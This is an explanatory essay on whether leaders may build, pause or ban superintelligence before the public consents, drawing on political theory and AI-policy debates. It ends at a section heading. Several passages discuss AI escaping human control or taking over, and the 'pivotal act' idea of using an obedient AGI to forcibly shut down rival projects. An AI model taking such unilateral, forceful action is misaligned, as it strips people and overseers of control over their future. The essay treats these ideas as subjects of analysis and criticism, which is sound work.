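# Should leaders act on superintelligence before the public agrees?

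## What the question asks

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". AFP, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), counted more than 700 names on the first day. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and by June 2026 the institute was listing 134,015 signatories.

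*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusual mix of signatories. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Pope's adviser on AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, places the letter between two from 2023. One called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the other only named extinction from AI as a risk that deserved global priority. Like the first letter, the 2025 one makes a specific demand, but it would not restrict ordinary AI.

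The safety condition is familiar because regulators already ask experts whether drugs and aircraft are safe. Under the buy-in condition, the signatories would keep the ban until the public wanted it lifted, even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, described the complaint behind this condition: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

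But the signatories require public support only for lifting the ban, not for imposing it (though the institute did publish a favourable poll the same day). A ban would also be a very large decision, so anyone who accepts the principle has to say whether it applies to those who want to stop as well as those who want to build. And if superintelligence is only a few years off, asking everyone could take longer than building it. May heads of government and company executives then take large, hard-to-reverse decisions before the public has agreed, or do stakes of that size make prior agreement more necessary?

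### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. Hardin's definition says "most cognitive tasks", while the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires "virtually all" of them. The difference matters because the AI systems of late 2026 were very uneven. They were extraordinary but did not qualify as superintelligence. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), described frontier models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. But in a test reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

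*Public buy-in* is broad, reasonably informed public support for a specific course of action. A two-year halt on larger models would have buy-in if most voters favoured it, knowing roughly what they would give up and what it might prevent. The absence of protest doesn't count as buy-in, and neither does using AI products, since millions of people use chatbots without ever having backed a plan to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task), or else people would get angry and stand in the way. Support won by salesmanship might be broad without being reasonably informed.

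*Consent* is a stricter standard. People must agree before the act, directly or through representatives, and must be able to refuse. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast development should go. The assembly's approval would be a form of consent if developers also had to obey its refusal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, held a consultation when it convened around 1,000 Americans to update Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's principles. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the industry asks people how they would adjust the technology, never whether it should exist, and that the companies alone decide what to do with the answers.

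A leader's *mandate* is the authority people give the leader to act for them, and the purposes they give it for. Voters who elect a president to run the country's defence give her a mandate to move warships, but probably not to decide whether humans remain the most capable minds on the planet. A mandate is *narrow* when it comes from few people, or is given for a limited purpose, and the leader uses it to make a decision that affects many more. A clear example is a chief executive whose board hired him to run a profitable company, and who uses that authority to train a system that could upend everybody's life.

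*Time pressure* exists when waiting for consent would cause serious loss or close off options. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published as its author's personal view, describes a month in which AI systems found critical security holes in core internet infrastructure. Holding a referendum on whether to patch them would not have made sense, because attackers might have found the same holes before the vote.

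*Ratification* is approval after the act, by a legislature, court or electorate that can reverse the act or punish those responsible. For example, a president might order a halt to one training run and give Congress sixty days to vote the order down. This works for a halt but not for the release of a system that has since escaped human control. Congress could punish the people responsible, but it couldn't get the system back.

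### Who acts, and how

Elected officials draw their authority from a whole electorate, and voters can remove them. But superintelligence would affect people far beyond any one country, so even an official who won by a landslide would be choosing for billions of people who had no vote. Executives of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, answer to boards and investors, a much smaller group than an electorate.

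Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shows how awkward the position is. By Obsolete's account, he wrote in September 2026 that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and he told CBS that a combination of democratic governments might share oversight of it, which he called "the work of years". In February he had suggested letting representative government contribute to Claude's constitution, then ruled it out for now because legislatures are so slow. Obsolete responds that a legitimate process would begin with whether to build the technology at all.

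Bold action can mean speeding development up, slowing it down or making a deal. To speed it up, a government could launch a national crash project, or a company could hand more of its research to its own models. To slow it down, a company could halt its own training, or a legislature could impose a pause or a ban. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Deals could range from a treaty between Washington and Beijing to a private understanding among companies about how fast to proceed.

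It's easy to demand consent only for the plans one dislikes. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and wants an international agreement with China, so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed", as Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in November 2026. He is recommending a bold step before the public agrees to it, in order to give the public time to decide. That may be the best reason for acting early, but people who would be harmed by a halt could still fairly ask who agreed to it.

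### Where the hurry comes from

Leaders who want to act before asking the public often point to a rival. On this argument, the United States must not let China develop superintelligence first, because whoever stops to ask the public loses and has to live with the winner's choices. Companies can reason about one another in the same way. But each side hurries because the other does, so an agreement that both could verify might remove most of the pressure. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told critics of such an agreement that China worries about existential risk too. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further and treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote while presenting themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe.

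Delay also has drawbacks. Proponents expect superintelligence to cure diseases, address climate change and end scarcity. If they're right, people will die each year from causes it could have prevented. Those deaths can't be undone, but for society as a whole the losses build up steadily and rule out few future options, because a cure that arrives two years late can still be used. This is a good reason to hold the debate quickly, though it also gives some weaker support for skipping it.

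Another worry is that AI progress will outrun institutions, and it often leads people to favour slowing down. Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the argument most fully in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that each gain speeds up the next.

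MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in notable frontier AI training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result roughly threefold a year. Refinements after training added perhaps another threefold, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Multiplied together, these gains exceed thirtyfold a year. Such growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Once AI's contribution is close to that of humans, the total starts to grow at something closer to AI's pace, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could then fit into less than ten years.

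To show how that would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The faster pace matters because human thought and official calendars don't speed up with everything else. They point to the covid vaccine, for which a key US regulatory meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

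None of this justifies leaders acting alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the dangers, and they want institutions that prevent it in place beforehand. If there will be no time to consult the public later, leaders have a reason to do it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slow experiments to hold back drug development more than mathematics or computer science, so the cures that make people want to hurry could arrive after the capabilities that make hurrying look dangerous. The whole argument also depends on AI actually being able to do the work of human researchers.

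### How fast AI was moving in late 2026

On that point the evidence was mixed. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Kokotajlo, whose median date for fully automated coding had been mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), now expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted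 that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The slower forecasts rely on data from everyday work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with humans still central. Mother Jones reported only a small rise in the rate at which OpenAI's models were progressing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the popular extrapolations imply, and that the gap is widening. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. The METR findings moved him strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion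 afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure AI progress. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. It had been doubling about every four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also tend to be ones that a computer can grade. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the results useful.

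Letting the public decide is also harder because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Citizens who hear that time is short therefore have to take that claim largely on trust, partly from a company with an interest in the answer.

### Four tests

The same four tests apply to a crash project, a pause and a treaty.

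1. Is the pressure real? A leader who invokes a deadline should be able to say what happens if everyone misses it, and who set it. Rivals can call off a race, at least in principle.
2. Would consent come too late? The answer depends on how soon the loss arrives and on the quickest credible way of asking. A legislature can sometimes vote within days, while a general election may be years off, and people who have argued the matter through in advance need less time when the moment comes.
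3. Do the leaders know better than the public? On technical facts they often do, if only because they have seen the unredacted pages. How much risk of catastrophe to accept for a chance at abundance is a different sort of question, and access to a company's internal data doesn't settle it.
4. Can the act be undone? A company that pauses can start again, though perhaps without the lead it had, and governments can write an exit clause into a treaty. Nobody knows how to recall a superintelligence that has escaped human control, so a vote held afterwards would have nothing left to decide.

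## The moral and political arguments

The case for letting leaders act first is mostly older than computers. Its parts come from writers who had kings, presidents, members of parliament and wartime cabinets in mind. Applied to superintelligence, it goes roughly like this:

1. Laws can't foresee every danger and assemblies are often slow, so an executive may sometimes act for the public good without legal authority.
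2. One person acts faster and more discreetly than an assembly, and voters know whom to blame afterwards.
3. Representatives owe voters their judgment, not their obedience.
4. When a community's survival is in imminent danger, its leaders may break rules that otherwise hold without exception.
5. Superintelligence creates that kind of danger, because somebody will build it carelessly or a rival will have it first, and public agreement would come too late.

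So leaders may act before the public agrees.

Whether superintelligence is that close is a factual question, and the evidence in late 2026 was mixed. The rest of the argument is political theory, and people who borrow the theorists' conclusions tend to leave out the conditions attached to them.

The idea that an executive may act without legal authority comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke called a ruler's power to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law, *prerogative*. In his example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but doing so may save the street when the house next door is burning. Locke argued that governments exist to preserve their members as far as possible, so an official who obeyed the law and let the street burn would defeat the law's purpose.

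Locke's prerogative lasts only until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled", so a ruler may act on it before a vote, but it doesn't replace the vote. The people may limit it by statute at any time. Locke worried about good rulers because people let them stretch their powers, and worse successors then cite the precedent. If a ruler who controls when parliament meets disagrees with the people about whether he has used his power properly, Locke sees no judge on earth who could settle the dispute. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resistance.

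A president who ordered a company to stop a training run for three weeks, until Congress was back in session, would be acting much as Locke describes. One who ran a secret national project for four years would not, since Congress would have met many times during the project. Prerogative rests on the trust that people place in their government, and Locke adds in chapter 13 of the *Second Treatise* that the purpose of a trust limits the power that comes with it. A company's chief executive has no prerogative, because nobody outside the company has entrusted them with the preservation of the public.

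Locke also held that people can't give a ruler the liberty to destroy them, because they have no liberty to destroy themselves. This argument should trouble anyone who thinks a referendum would be enough to authorize a large risk of extinction, although accepting a risk is different from inviting destruction.

Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius, made the argument about speed in *The Federalist 70* (1788). He said that one person will generally show more decision, secrecy and dispatch than a larger group. He also made a less familiar argument about blame. When several people share executive power, each can claim that the others overruled him, and voters can't tell whom to punish. This second argument fits the AI race fairly well, though it doesn't help the companies' case. If five developers each say they'd slow down if only the others did, the public can't tell who is responsible for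 the pace.

This would favour handing the decision to one accountable official, but Hamilton didn't want that official to decide everything. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there promotes deliberation and checks the majority's excesses. Stopping one dangerous training run looks like an executive's job, but whether a country should try to build something that outperforms all its citizens looks like a question for a legislature.

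People who argue for disregarding public opinion usually cite Edmund Burke. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), given just after he won a seat in Parliament, Burke rejected the view, endorsed by his fellow member for Bristol, that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. He said that a representative owes voters his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. A leader who thinks voters have misunderstood superintelligence could use Burke's argument to justify acting before they agree.

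But Burke's reason was that government is a matter of reasoning, and it makes no sense to settle the answer before the discussion, or to let people 300 miles away dictate the outcome of arguments they haven't heard. He was defending members who had listened to a debate in an open assembly. An executive who decides in private, before any assembly has debated the matter, makes the mistake Burke objected to. Burke's voters could also still vote him out. By 1780 his independence had annoyed them so much that he couldn't win, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from a patron, according to the introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*.

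Michael Walzer, a contemporary American theorist of war, goes furthest. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he describes a *supreme emergency* as a danger that is imminent, unusual and horrifying. His main case is Britain in 1940. He argues, with some hesitation, that the threat of a Nazi victory could justify bombing German cities, although that meant deliberately killing civilians. He thinks a government that does this still does wrong and remains guilty of it. He also thinks it mustn't cause something even worse, and his example is the destruction of humanity. A leader who rushes to build superintelligence before a rival does may be risking that destruction.

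Philosophers disagree about how much Walzer permits. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the doctrine as tightly limited, while Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds it too vague to accept as it stands. Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether it applies neutrally, so that one's enemies could use it too. That would be a serious problem for AI, because Washington and Beijing could each invoke an emergency on the grounds that the other might win, and each government's emergency measures would then give the other grounds for its own.

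Walzer was also writing about what a government may do to enemy civilians. Others have asked whether his doctrine could cover epidemics or asteroids, where there is no enemy. Even if it does, being allowed to harm outsiders to save a community doesn't entitle anyone to decide for that community without asking it. *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2009) defines an emergency more plainly, as a risk of significant harm that people must act urgently to avert or reduce. A leaking laboratory would qualify, and a race that both sides could call off might qualify on any given day, but only because neither side has done so.

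### The pivotal act

People in AI circles have had much the same argument about the *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) responds to acquaintances of Critch who thought that a team with a safe and obedient AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave the best-known example, which is to burn all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He thinks nothing gentler would work. In his view, better public debate would be good but wouldn't stop another lab from destroying the world six months later, and anything powerful enough to stop every lab is dangerous in itself.

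Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepts that a small group will probably have to do something like this, and asks how it can avoid ruling everyone afterwards. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there isn't one, the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He argues that those people should end the immediate danger but must leave the long-term future to some process that allows for moral progress, without fixing in place the values of a company, a nation or even the whole of present-day humanity. To show why, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent 2,000 years ago.

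This proviso matters because it separates authority to handle an emergency from authority to redesign society, a distinction Locke would have recognised. Soares is much less convincing on why anybody would keep to it. He argues that people able to solve such a hard technical problem would be unusually sane, and that the researchers he knows take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. But the first people to control a superintelligence may be executives or generals, and technical skill isn't much evidence that someone will give up power. He describes no way to make them hand power back if they change their minds.

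Critch objects to planning a pivotal act as much as to the act itself. A lab that intends to destroy everyone else's chips will frighten other labs into trying to get there first. It also has to recruit people who are willing to violate property law and national borders, and its chief executive must wonder whether one of them will walk out with a thumb drive and use an AI against him. In the comments on his post on the forum LessWrong, Critch argued that nobody can evaluate the act apart from the fear and panic that would come before it. One reader acknowledged the argument but replied that the trouble such plans cause doesn't settle whether to aim for a pivotal act.

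Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) gives the example of a much more secure internet, with devices in many countries that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for one institution to impose this system on the world, but if several states and companies built and installed the pieces separately, none of them would change the whole world at once. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused.

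He's right that sharing the work among many actors doesn't make it gentle. But if a process needs several governments to go ahead, each of them can refuse, which brings it closer to consent, even if only the powerful are consenting.

The two camps also disagree about time. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, expected one to five years between AI that matches top scientists and AI that far surpasses them, and he thought most hopes for governance needed about fifty. A critic in the comments noted that Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. If treaties can move that fast, the time needed for diplomacy is fairly close to the time Bensinger feared would be available. Soares later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, with its buy-in condition, although he told readers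 he would have written a different one, as thezvi reports.

### The case for consent

The opposing argument also has five premises:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their agreement, unless the exposure belongs to a fair system of risks that benefits them too.
2. People whose interests a decision may affect should have a say in it.
3. Political power is legitimate only if the people who live under it can assess the reasons for it and can see that it treats them as equals.
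4. Large and varied groups often judge better than small groups of experts.
5. Building superintelligence would put everyone at risk of death or a lasting loss of control, and nobody could reverse it if it went wrong.

So anyone who wants to build it needs agreement first.

The premise about risk comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), which starts from everyone's right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm. Applied strictly, this right would forbid driving, so Hansson allows exposure when it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads. This test is more demanding than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a big enough gain for some people can outweigh a danger to others, because it requires the arrangement to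 be good for each person exposed.

Superintelligence might pass that test for an eighty-year-old man with cancer, but it would be less likely to pass it for a healthy child, who has decades to lose and could wait for a safer version. A system in which a few companies choose the risk and keep most of the profits doesn't look equitable, even if the expected benefits are large.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin asks who should get a vote. He starts from the common idea that the people a decision affects should make it. But he points out that who is affected depends on what the voters choose and on which options reach the ballot, so nobody can use the result to decide who gets to vote. He would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most issues means nearly everyone on earth. Goodin knows that a global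 electorate is a long way off, so as a fallback he suggests limiting what a country may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them. The fallback works for acid rain but not for extinction, and it isn't obvious what would compensate people who had permanently lost control of their future.

The principle also applies to a ban. If the United States and China stopped superintelligence by treaty, people in Lagos who might have gained a cure from the technology would have had no vote on the treaty either.

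John Rawls set a standard that governments can meet. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse as free and equal people. On fundamental questions, officials should also give reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies could accept. Preventing a war might be such a reason, but fulfilling humanity's cosmic destiny would not. Rawls doesn't require a referendum on every policy, so a pause under a valid statute could meet his standard even if many people disliked it. But citizens can't assess a reason when the evidence for it is secret, as with the pages that Anthropic redacted.

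The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that having good reasons isn't enough to justify overruling others, because people will go on disagreeing about justice and everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience. A person who overrules the rest because he thinks he judges better is therefore likely to favour people like himself, and the others can see it. A society treats its members as equals, in a way they can all recognise, by giving everyone an equal say. If this argument is applied to AI, the main worry would be that even thoughtful engineers assume everyone shares their tolerance for risk.

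Hélène Landemore, who wants a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that democracies tend to get better answers. Part of her case is the jury theorem, an old mathematical result about majority votes. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two options, and voters decide independently. A majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. She also relies on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

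The same mathematics can also count against majority rule. If each of 10,001 independent voters has a 49% chance of being right, the majority will choose the worse option about 98% of the time. Voters who read the same alarming headlines aren't independent. Hong and Page also assume that whenever the group is stuck below the best answer, somebody in it can find an improvement. That isn't a safe assumption when the question is how to control a superintelligence, because experts can't yet answer it either. Landemore's argument is better suited to questions like how a change would affect ordinary lives, where a nurse and a farmer know things that an AI researcher doesn't. The case for consent doesn't depend on her argument, because people can have a right to refuse a risk even if they aren't especially good at estimating it.

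### Objections to asking first

A reader of thezvi asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and listed fire, the printing press, cars and television. Almost none has, but there are exceptions. Austria had already built its first nuclear power station when voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. More often, legislatures decide on the public's behalf, as they do when they require safety trials for drugs. More importantly, societies could reasonably adopt cars without a vote because they could regulate them later, and they kept that choice throughout the twentieth century. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would end that choice, the precedents are of little use as a guide.

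Another objection is that people have already consented by using AI. Locke made a similar argument about governments in the *Second Treatise*, where he says that merely travelling on a country's highway gives tacit consent to its laws. David Hume answered this kind of argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), saying that one might as well claim a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave. Superintelligence would also affect people who have never used a chatbot, and they could not opt out either.

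The worry about unanimity is more serious. If everyone at risk must agree, one person could block any decision. Hansson accepts this point in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), where he argues that the consent patients give to doctors is a poor model for decisions that affect whole populations, partly because giving everyone a veto would be unworkable. He adds that asking people to approve or reject a finished plan gives them too little say, since somebody else has already chosen the options. A fair procedure would therefore involve people early and give them equal votes, with protection for those who lose.

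That answers the practical problem but not all of the moral one. Suppose 60% of voters accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for the chance of much longer lives. The other 40% had a vote, but they face the same risk of death as the people who outvoted them. Majority rule works best when the losers can try again at the next election. On Christiano's argument, a vote is still the fairest way to decide, but the right Hansson describes explains why a narrow majority shouldn't feel comfortable with the result.

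Inaction also needs to be justified, because someone who dies of a disease that superintelligence would have cured never agreed to wait. Defenders of consent sometimes reply that harming people is worse than failing to help them, but a legal ban also stops other people from building what might have been the cure. So neither course has everyone's consent, though a temporary halt usually does more to preserve people's ability to give or refuse it later.

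### Ball against Tegmark

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the most developed case against making builders wait. In late 2025 he debated it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, on a podcast Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball's first concern is that a ban would concentrate power. He argues that someone has to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. A ban that lasts until it is safe would therefore have to exempt some approved group, and that group would hold a monopoly, possibly as a global cartel of governments. thezvi summarises Ball's position as a choice between building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible and accepting a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Ball told Tegmark that tyranny frightened him more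 than losing to China. He described a state in which a small group controls an instrument of force, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little practical agency.

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI, replied that people can establish that they share an aim before they work out the policy. He questioned whether a ban would have to take the form Ball assumed, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before they had legal definitions of "child" or "labour". Ball said that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and he has a point. An inspector can see a child in a factory but may struggle to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

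Still, under the proposal, the monopoly Ball describes would arise only if somebody kept building during the ban. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". That surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that "until proven safe" was there to win over people like Ball. A halt that allowed safety research on existing models, but no attempt at a more capable one, would create less of a monopoly, though researchers would also learn less about the systems that worry them. A race can also end in a monopoly, because a lab or government that gets far enough ahead will hold the same instrument of force without having needed anyone's approval.

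Ball also thinks American government is meant to react. People build and use a technology, and courts deal with the first harms through lawsuits. Companies then settle on standards from experience, and the state turns those standards into law only later. If officials write rules too early, they can lock in bad assumptions. His example is the Food and Drug Administration, which tests medicines for their average effect on large groups, even though one person's cancer may differ from another's. He also notes that the founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and made new laws hard to pass.

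Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars and fire, but argued that technology eventually becomes so powerful that even one mistake is too many. Nobody proposes selling hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulating them only after the first nuclear winter. Ball conceded part of this. If an AI helped someone cause a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage, he said, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated. When Ball said that a company would be liable if its superintelligence did harm, Tegmark objected that nobody would be left to compensate if humanity went extinct.

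Ball prefers to control the dangers he finds credible, such as engineered viruses, at physical chokepoints, for example by making DNA suppliers screen their orders. He also doubts that any leading company would release a model that looked likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide hadn't known what their drug would do. He wrongly said that it injured more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 worldwide, few of them American, because the FDA had refused to approve it. The correct history supports his argument better, since it shows a regulator preventing a disaster by demanding evidence first.

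Tegmark wants something similar for AI. Companies would have to show independent experts that a system won't, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or escape control, and the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Ball worries that such an agency wouldn't limit itself to dangers like these. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he expects it would decide nine to nothing that the model wasn't, and that arrangement wouldn't worry him. But he fears that a panel with union representatives and other interest groups might block a useful model because it threatened jobs.

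Neither Tegmark nor Ball said much about the public. An FDA for AI could satisfy the Statement's condition about safety, but it would drop the condition about public buy-in, because a panel of experts would decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Ball noticed that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. Tegmark could answer that a legislature would create the agency and could abolish it, so the public would consent through its representatives. That answer is reasonable, but it would make Ball's fear about jobs partly a fear of public consent, since voters might want workers' interests represented on the panel.

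Most of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at 0.01% "or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nothing like an FDA for AI existed. If Tegmark is anywhere near right, waiting for demonstrated harm is reckless. Even Ball's figure isn't trivial, because a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 deaths on average. Ball can fairly reply that regulation has its own risks and that almost anything could be justified by pointing to a tiny probability of enormous harm. But on Hansson's view, Ball's estimate is not an adequate reply to people who would rather not take the risk.

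### Restoring an order or replacing it

In both Locke's house fire and Hamilton's defence against invaders, people expect their old life back when the emergency is over. Hamilton mentions that the Roman republic often turned to a dictator in a crisis. In the early republic, a dictator served for up to six months and then returned power to the usual magistrates. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator suspends a constitution to save it, while a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to make a new one. Most defences of emergency power, including Locke's and Hamilton's, are about the commissarial kind.

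Leaders who build superintelligence in an emergency would be doing something closer to Schmitt's sovereign dictatorship, whatever they intended. Even if everything went well, people would live in a world where machines did nearly all intellectual work better than they did, and no legislature could vote to go back to the old one. The theorists of prerogative offer no support for this, because their argument requires a familiar order to return to, people who can judge what the ruler has done, and a ruler who is still in charge at the end.

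A pause fits the old model much better. It leaves people, laws and companies roughly where they were, and a legislature can end it. A treaty can fit too, if it has an exit clause and doesn't depend on a secret bargain. Soares's pivotal act fits only in part. Like a commissarial dictator, the group would aim to end a danger and return the decision to humanity, but it would first have to build an extremely powerful AI, which is the least reversible step. Soares himself thought developers would most likely fail to align their AI and destroy everyone.

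So the emergency argument is stronger for a pause than for building. Someone who thinks delay is irreversible will object that this comparison is unfair, for at least three reasons. Deaths during a pause are permanent, and Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate when they would outweigh the risks of going ahead. A country that stops while a rival continues may permanently lose its lead, and with it any influence over what gets built. Controls may also outlast their reason, as Ball fears, because the agencies and companies that benefit from them will fight to keep them.

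The deaths that would occur during a delay are the hardest objection for a believer in consent to dismiss. The case for consent began with individuals, and a dying woman can't recover from a delay even if society as a whole can. She has a claim to a chance of rescue, which must be weighed against the claims of everyone the attempt might kill, including people who could have had the same cure a few years later. Her claim is a good reason to keep any pause short and to exempt medical tools that don't need superintelligence. It would justify rushing ahead without a vote only if the risk were very low or the delay very long, and other people are entitled to dispute both estimates.

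The argument about rivals depends on whether they would really continue, so it is weak against a pause that both sides can verify and stronger against a unilateral one. If a leader stops alone, wrongly expecting rivals to stop as well, the pause might also replace the old order with a new one chosen by somebody else.

An expiry date in the order can partly address Ball's worry about permanence, since the pause would end unless the legislature renewed it. Locke's argument implies the same limit, because his ruler acts only while the assembly isn't there yet, and that reason usually no longer holds after a few weeks. An executive might therefore be justified in stopping a training run for ninety days without asking anyone, but keeping it stopped for five years would need a vote.

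## What models and simulation games say about racing and waiting

The right length for a pause depends partly on how the number of people who would die during it compares with the risk that everyone dies without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through this calculation in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* convinced many readers that AI could wipe out humanity, and some of them were shocked to find him mostly in favour of moving quickly.

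Bostrom thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. Building superintelligence is, in his view, unlike Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that worked as intended to cure most of what kills them. The patient may still have reasons to wait, such as a better surgeon next year, but each day of waiting adds a small risk of death.

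### Launching now, later or never

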